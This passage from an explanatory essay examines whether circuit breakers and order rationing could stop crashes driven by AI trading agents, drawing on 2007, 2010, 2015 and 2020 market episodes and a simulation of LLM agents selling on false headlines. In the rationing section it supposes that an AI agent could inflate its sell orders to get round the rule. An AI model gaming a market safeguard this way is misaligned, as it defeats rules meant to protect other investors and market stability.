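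The losses of quantitative hedge funds in August 2007 are a much better match. These funds used statistical models to choose which stocks to buy and which to sell short, and many had chosen similar stocks. Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo, finance researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied what happened by simulating a simple strategy that bought recent losers and sold short recent winners. Without borrowing, the strategy lost almost 7% between 7 and 9 August, and funds that had borrowed heavily would have lost several times as much. The strategy then gained almost 6% on 10 August.

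Khandani and Lo thought that at least one large fund had closed its positions quickly, probably because it needed cash after losses elsewhere. It sold the stocks it owned and bought back those it had sold short. That moved prices against every fund with similar positions, and some of them had to cut their positions too, causing further losses. Khandani and Lo inferred this from prices and could not see who was trading, so neither the first seller nor the buyers are known for certain.

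This is the clearest case of similar models leading to shared losses. It also challenges the idea that contrarian machines would be enough to stabilise a market, because contrarian funds became sellers themselves once they had to raise cash.

But most investors would not have noticed. Because the funds were buying some stocks while selling others, their trades largely cancelled out in the market as a whole, and the S&P 500 rose on 7 and 8 August. To cause a general crash, similar funds would have to hold mostly the same kind of bet on the whole market, such as stocks bought with borrowed money.

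### False news in real markets

On 7 April 2025, during the sell-off over President Trump's tariffs, a real false report tested markets much as the faked speech does in Rickards's story. Soon after 10 a.m., posts on the social network X falsely claimed that the White House adviser Kevin Hassett had said Trump was considering a 90-day pause in tariffs for every country except China. The television channel CNBC repeated the claim on air, and the news agency Reuters picked it up from CNBC.

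The S&P 500 had been down more than 4% early that morning. It rose on the false news to more than 3% up on the day, then lost the gain within minutes once the White House called the report fake. It closed 0.2% lower. Nobody has published a breakdown of who bought and sold, so it isn't clear how much of the trading was done by AI, or whether similar models made the jump larger.

Rickards is therefore right that a false report can move the whole market before anyone checks it, especially if a trusted broadcaster repeats it. The same speed helped correct the mistake. The false report was good news, though, and rising prices do not trigger stop-losses or force investors who have borrowed money to sell.

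An earlier hoax did spread bad news. In April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report explosions at the White House. The S&P 500 fell by about 1% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly when the agency said the report was false. In both hoaxes, a believable denial came soon. In Rickards's scenario, the manipulators prevent such a denial by planting a second fake on the Federal Reserve's own website. Neither hoax shows how far prices would fall if investors had no source they could trust.

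## Whether circuit breakers can stop machines

Neither hoax moved prices far enough for US exchanges to stop all trading. In the crash Rickards describes, prices fall through every circuit-breaker threshold in a few hours, and he says halts would only delay the collapse.

### The current rules

US exchanges use two kinds of automatic halt. Market-wide circuit breakers measure the S&P 500's fall from the previous day's close. *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, a guide on the SEC's website for investors, gives three thresholds:

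| Fall in the S&P 500 | Before 3:25 p.m. | At or after 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 13% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 20% | Trading ends for the day | Trading ends for the day |

The 7% and 13% halts can each happen only once a day.

The other rule, limit up-limit down, covers single stocks. It sets a band around a stock's average price over the previous five minutes, and no trade can take place outside the band. For most large stocks the band is 5% either way, so a stock that has averaged $100 can't trade below $95. If the price is stuck at the edge for 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes, then resumes with an auction that matches buy and sell orders at a single price.

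The exchanges adopted the first circuit breakers in 1988, in response to the October 1987 crash, and have had trouble choosing the thresholds ever since. The original rules stopped trading for an hour when the Dow fell 250 points, then about 12%, and for two hours at 400 points. As the Dow rose, a fixed number of points became a smaller percentage, and in October 1997 a fall of about 7% closed the market for the day. The exchanges then raised the first threshold to 10%, so the circuit breakers did not trigger in the flash crash of 2010, when the Dow fell about 9%. They adopted the present thresholds in 2012 and introduced limit up-limit down in 2013.

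### Time to talk

In the interview published by The Singju Post, Rickards said circuit breakers were meant "to give people time to talk", so that somebody would offer to buy. He credited the idea to David Mullins, a former colleague who worked with Nicholas Brady on the study of the 1987 crash. Rickards argued that computers don't hold conversations during a halt, and so "in the age of AI, circuit breakers don't work".

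Rickards is roughly right about the purpose of circuit breakers. IEX's *Price Discovery During Market Wide Circuit Breakers* quotes the official aim of the 1988 system, which included an "enhanced opportunity to assess information". But buyers can use a halt without talking to one another. They can check whether a report is true, work out what a stock is worth and enter an order for the auction, and a program can do all of this too. The pause before futures recovered in 2010 lasted five seconds, too short for a conversation. A 15-minute halt also gives the owner of a trading agent time to switch it off.

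### March 2020

Rickards's own example of a fast crash is a good test. He told Financial Sense that the fall of March 2020 was the fastest of its size in history, and in the same interview he described a future crash "blowing through circuit breakers" until the exchanges shut. The S&P 500 lost 34% between 19 February and 23 March 2020 as Covid-19 spread. Trading halted four times, each time at the 7% threshold. The exchanges' own review, the MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), gives the details:

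| Date | Halt began | Day's lowest point | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | −8.01% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | −9.58% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | −12.18% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | −9.83% | −5.2% |

The index fell further after every halt, but its decline never reached 13%. In Rickards's scenario, the index falls from the first threshold to the second in less than a minute of trading.

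The halts did not end the crash, and on 23 March the index closed almost 7% below its level on the day of the last halt. That morning the Federal Reserve had promised to buy as many government bonds as necessary and to support lending to companies, and Congress was close to agreeing a relief package of about $2 trillion. The index rose more than 9% the next day. So Rickards is right that halts only delay a fall, at least when investors have a real reason to sell, but a delay can be useful if it gives a government two weeks to act.

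The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts had worked as intended and seemed to have calmed the market without causing harm. Every S&P 500 stock resumed trading within 15 minutes of the end of each halt, and prices were less volatile after the reopening auctions. The firms that normally traded most had not withdrawn, since they generally made up a larger share of trading in the reopening auctions than in ordinary opening auctions.

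The exchanges were judging their own rules, with advice from large trading firms, and their review could not show what would have happened without the halts. Three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, when prices are usually most volatile, so some of the calm might have come anyway. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* tried to separate the effect of the halts from other changes. It found that the halts made prices more volatile and trading more expensive immediately after the reopening, but also increased purchases of the stocks that had fallen most. Investment Executive reported that the World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade group, similarly found that selling pressure eased after the halts, although the gap between buying and selling prices widened.

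This is fairly strong evidence against the claim that halts can't work when computers place the orders, since US stock trading was already largely automated in March 2020. But LLM trading agents did not exist then, and people still made many of the decisions behind the automated orders.

### When halts do harm

On the morning of 24 August 2015, US markets opened sharply lower after a steep fall in Chinese shares. The S&P 500 did not fall far enough to trigger a market-wide halt, but InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reported 1,278 trading pauses in individual securities. Most were in exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which hold a collection of stocks or other assets and trade like a single stock. *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* (Gerig and Murphy, 2016) found that trading paused at least once in 302 of 1,569 ETFs.

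An ETF's price normally stays close to the value of its holdings because traders buy the fund when it is cheaper than the stocks it holds. That morning many of those stocks had not opened, so traders couldn't tell what the funds were worth. The pauses made the recovery harder. According to Financial Advisor's *NYSE Arca Rules Partly Responsible for August ETF Rout, SEC Says*, the exchange's narrow price bands limited how quickly a fund could rebound after a pause, and may have set off further pauses. The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017) looked at 462 ETFs, of which 90 paused. Fifty of those paused more than four times, and one paused 11 times.

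The SEC analysis compares several funds that track the S&P 500 and ought to have nearly identical prices. Trading in the largest never paused, and its price stayed close to that of S&P 500 futures. Trading in a rival iShares fund paused twice, and between the pauses, the gap between its buying and selling prices was more than 250 times its usual size. The pauses may have been a result of that fund's troubles as well as a cause. Still, a safeguard that treats each security separately can disrupt the links between securities that keep their prices in line.

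Some evidence supports single-stock pauses. In *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Associated Events*, SEC economists Moise and Flaherty (2017) found that after a pause, prices tended to return to the band they had just left. This suggests that many of the moves came from a brief shortage of orders rather than news about the company.

Halts can also do harm before they start. If investors expect trading to stop, they have a reason to sell while they still can, and their selling makes the halt more likely. The finance researcher Avanidhar Subrahmanyam described this "magnet effect" in a theoretical paper in 1994. The most famous case is China's. In January 2016 it introduced a 15-minute halt at a 5% fall and closed the market for the day at 7%. On 7 January the market reached both thresholds within half an hour of opening, and the regulator suspended the system that evening, after four days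 in use. In New York in 1997, too, the Dow fell from the first threshold to the second, which closed the market, in only 24 minutes of trading.

In both cases the second threshold was close to the first, and crossing it ended trading for the day. The present US thresholds are further apart. The MWCB Working Group saw no magnet effect at 7% or 13% in March 2020, since prices passed 7% without reaching 13%, though four days are not much evidence. It drew no conclusion about 20%, which the market has never reached under the present rules. The effect should be strongest there, because anyone who hasn't sold by then must wait until the next day. If AI agents learn to get out first, as Rickards expects, a market already down 17% or 18% would be in real danger of falling to 20%.

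### A simulated crash with AI traders

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, tested halts on simulated traders that behave like LLMs. They first measured how LLMs trade, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model received 108 market descriptions three times. Each description gave recent prices and a holding of 300 shares, either just bought or held at a 3% loss. Half of the descriptions included an unsourced headline saying that the company was under investigation for accounting irregularities.

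With the headline, DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time and Luna sold 77% of the time, almost always the whole holding. Without it, Luna never traded. DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases when the price had dropped 6% in five minutes and its holding was already losing money. Gemini often bought after a fall if it had just acquired its shares, but sometimes sold if it was losing money.

Wang and Saxena then simulated a market for one stock with a fair value of $100. "Value traders" buy when the price is below $100 and sell when it is above. Each AI agent holds 300 shares. Every four minutes, it buys or sells with the probability the researchers had measured for its model in a similar situation. In one set of runs, an outside seller sells 220,000 shares in five minutes, which lowers the price by 9.2%, about as much as in the flash crash of 2010. In another set, the false headline reaches nearly all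 the agents.

With 400 DeepSeek agents, the 9.2% fall became 17.3%, which corresponds to a k of about 0.47 in the feedback formula given earlier. With 400 Gemini agents the fall was 10.8%, and with Luna it stayed at 9.2%, because Luna does not sell on prices alone. The danger therefore came from selling at a loss when prices drop, which not every model did. When the DeepSeek agents made decisions every minute instead of every four minutes, the fall reached 35.9%, which supports Rickards's view that faster machines mean deeper crashes.

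The researchers tried several safeguards, with these results for 400 DeepSeek agents:

| Safeguard | Deepest fall, outside seller | Deepest fall, false headline |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.3% | 9.6% |
| Limit up-limit down | 12.9% | 8.2% |
| Automatic freeze | 9.2% | 1.1% |
| Hard loss limits | 9.2% | 3.6% |
| Freeze and loss limits | 9.2% | 1.1% |
| No AI agents | 9.2% | 0.1% |

In the outside seller's crash, limit up-limit down paused trading about twice per run and removed more than half of the extra fall. So a pause can help even when the sellers are machines. After the false headline, however, limit up-limit down didn't pause trading in any of 300 runs across all three models with 200 or 400 agents. The agents sold over about four minutes, and the five-minute average that sets the band fell along with the price.

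For example, a stock could stay at $100 for a minute and then slide evenly to $92 over the next four. Its five-minute average would be $96.80, and a band 5% below that would be at $91.96, so the price would have fallen 8% without touching the band. The real rule is slightly stricter than the simulated one, because exchanges move the band only when the average has changed by at least 1%. In this example, that delay would leave the band just above $92, so a real market might have paused trading during some of the simulated falls.

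A more important difference from Rickards's crash is that the simulation has only one stock and no market-wide circuit breaker. A market-wide breaker measures the fall from the previous day's close, which does not move as prices drop. An 8% slide in the S&P 500 over four minutes would trigger a trading halt at 7%.

The two safeguards that worked best act on the agents without waiting for an LLM's answer. The freeze blocks their new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall. The loss limit stops an agent from trading once it has lost 3% on a full holding. Together they prevented the agents from deepening the outside crash and reduced the fall after the headline to about 1%.

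The loss limit stops the agent without selling its shares. When Wang and Saxena replaced it with an ordinary stop-loss at the same 3%, which does sell them, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs, as each group of sales pushed more agents past their limit. This result closely resembles the crash in Rickards's October column and is the best support for his warning about identical stop-losses. It also shows that the selling rule can do more damage than the AI.

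The simulation has other limits:

- Its market is thin. Selling about $12 million of stock over ten minutes lowers the price by 2.6%, so a heavily traded company would need many more agents for the same effect.
- The agents act on similar schedules. When each had its own, of between one and ten minutes, the outside crash reached 13.3% instead of 17.3%, and only 13% of headline runs had a fall of 5% or more.
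- The models were not the strongest available in late 2026, and the measured probabilities rest on nine answers per situation. A check in which Luna made live decisions gave much the same results as its measured probabilities.
- The value traders never panic or run out of money. Halving their number deepened the outside crash with DeepSeek agents to 31.6%.

The freeze works so well partly because it stops the AI sellers while the value traders keep buying. If AI did most of the trading, as Rickards expects, a freeze might stop the buyers too. Something similar happened in 2010, when trading firms' automatic stops left some individual stocks with hardly any buyers.

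### Tapping the brakes

Rickards compares a crash to driving on ice, where a driver should tap the brakes because slamming on them causes a skid. In an interview published by The Singju Post, he proposed that instead of halting trading, exchanges fill only part of each sell order. They would fill half after the market dropped by a certain amount and a tenth after a further drop, with the rest waiting in a queue. He did not say how large either drop would be.

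Suppose an investor enters an order to sell 1,000 shares after the market passes the first threshold. The exchange sells 500 and queues 500. The market then falls past the second threshold, and a second investor enters an order to sell another 1,000. The exchange sells 100 and queues 900, which leaves 1,400 shares waiting. Rickards did not explain when the waiting shares would trade, or whose would go first.

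If nobody changed their behaviour, this could work well. Filling half of each sale would halve the feedback, as new buyers did in the earlier example, where the total fall shrank from 20% to less than 7%. Filling a tenth would keep the total fall to about 4.3%. Buyers would also keep getting new prices, which they don't during a halt.

But the queued shares are still for sale. Buyers who know that 1,400 shares are queued have good reason to hold off until those shares have been sold. In 1987, traders sold ahead of the portfolio insurers for much the same reason. Hiding the size of the queue might not help, since frightened buyers could imagine a larger one.

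Traders would also inflate their orders. If the exchange fills half of each order, someone who wants to sell 1,000 shares can enter an order for 2,000, or for 10,000 if it fills only a tenth. If everyone does this, as many shares reach the market as before, and the queue is full of shares that nobody meant to sell. An AI agent could easily work this out. Exchanges could limit orders to shares the seller owns, but large funds own far more than they usually want to sell in a day. Exchanges could also ban cancellations, which would make inflated orders risky, but then investors who changed their minds as prices recovered would have to sell anyway.

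Similar rationing went wrong in this way at the European Central Bank, which in 1999 and 2000 lent to banks at a fixed rate and gave each the same fraction of what it had requested. The banks asked for more and more, until in June 2000 they were getting less than 1% of what they requested. The central bank then switched to having them bid on the interest rate.

Rationing might also have a magnet effect, because a seller who acts just before the threshold gets the whole order filled. US money market funds had a similar problem in March 2020. The rules allowed some funds to restrict withdrawals once their most easily sold assets fell below 30% of the total, and Lei Li and colleagues found that investors left faster as funds approached that line. In 2023, the SEC removed the link between the threshold and withdrawal restrictions. The incentive to sell early would be weaker under Rickards's plan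 than under a full halt, because half of a late order would still go through.

The simulation did not include rationing, but Wang and Saxena tested slower selling. The outside crash reached 17.3% when each DeepSeek agent sold in a single order, 13.2% when it split the sale into two equal orders, and 11.2% when it used four. So spreading out sales helps, as Rickards supposes, but less than the loss limit, which kept the fall at 9.2%. An agent that has hit its loss limit keeps its shares, leaves no queue behind, and gains nothing by entering a larger order. Brokers could also add such a limit more easily than exchanges could ration every sale, because US rules already require brokers to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits.
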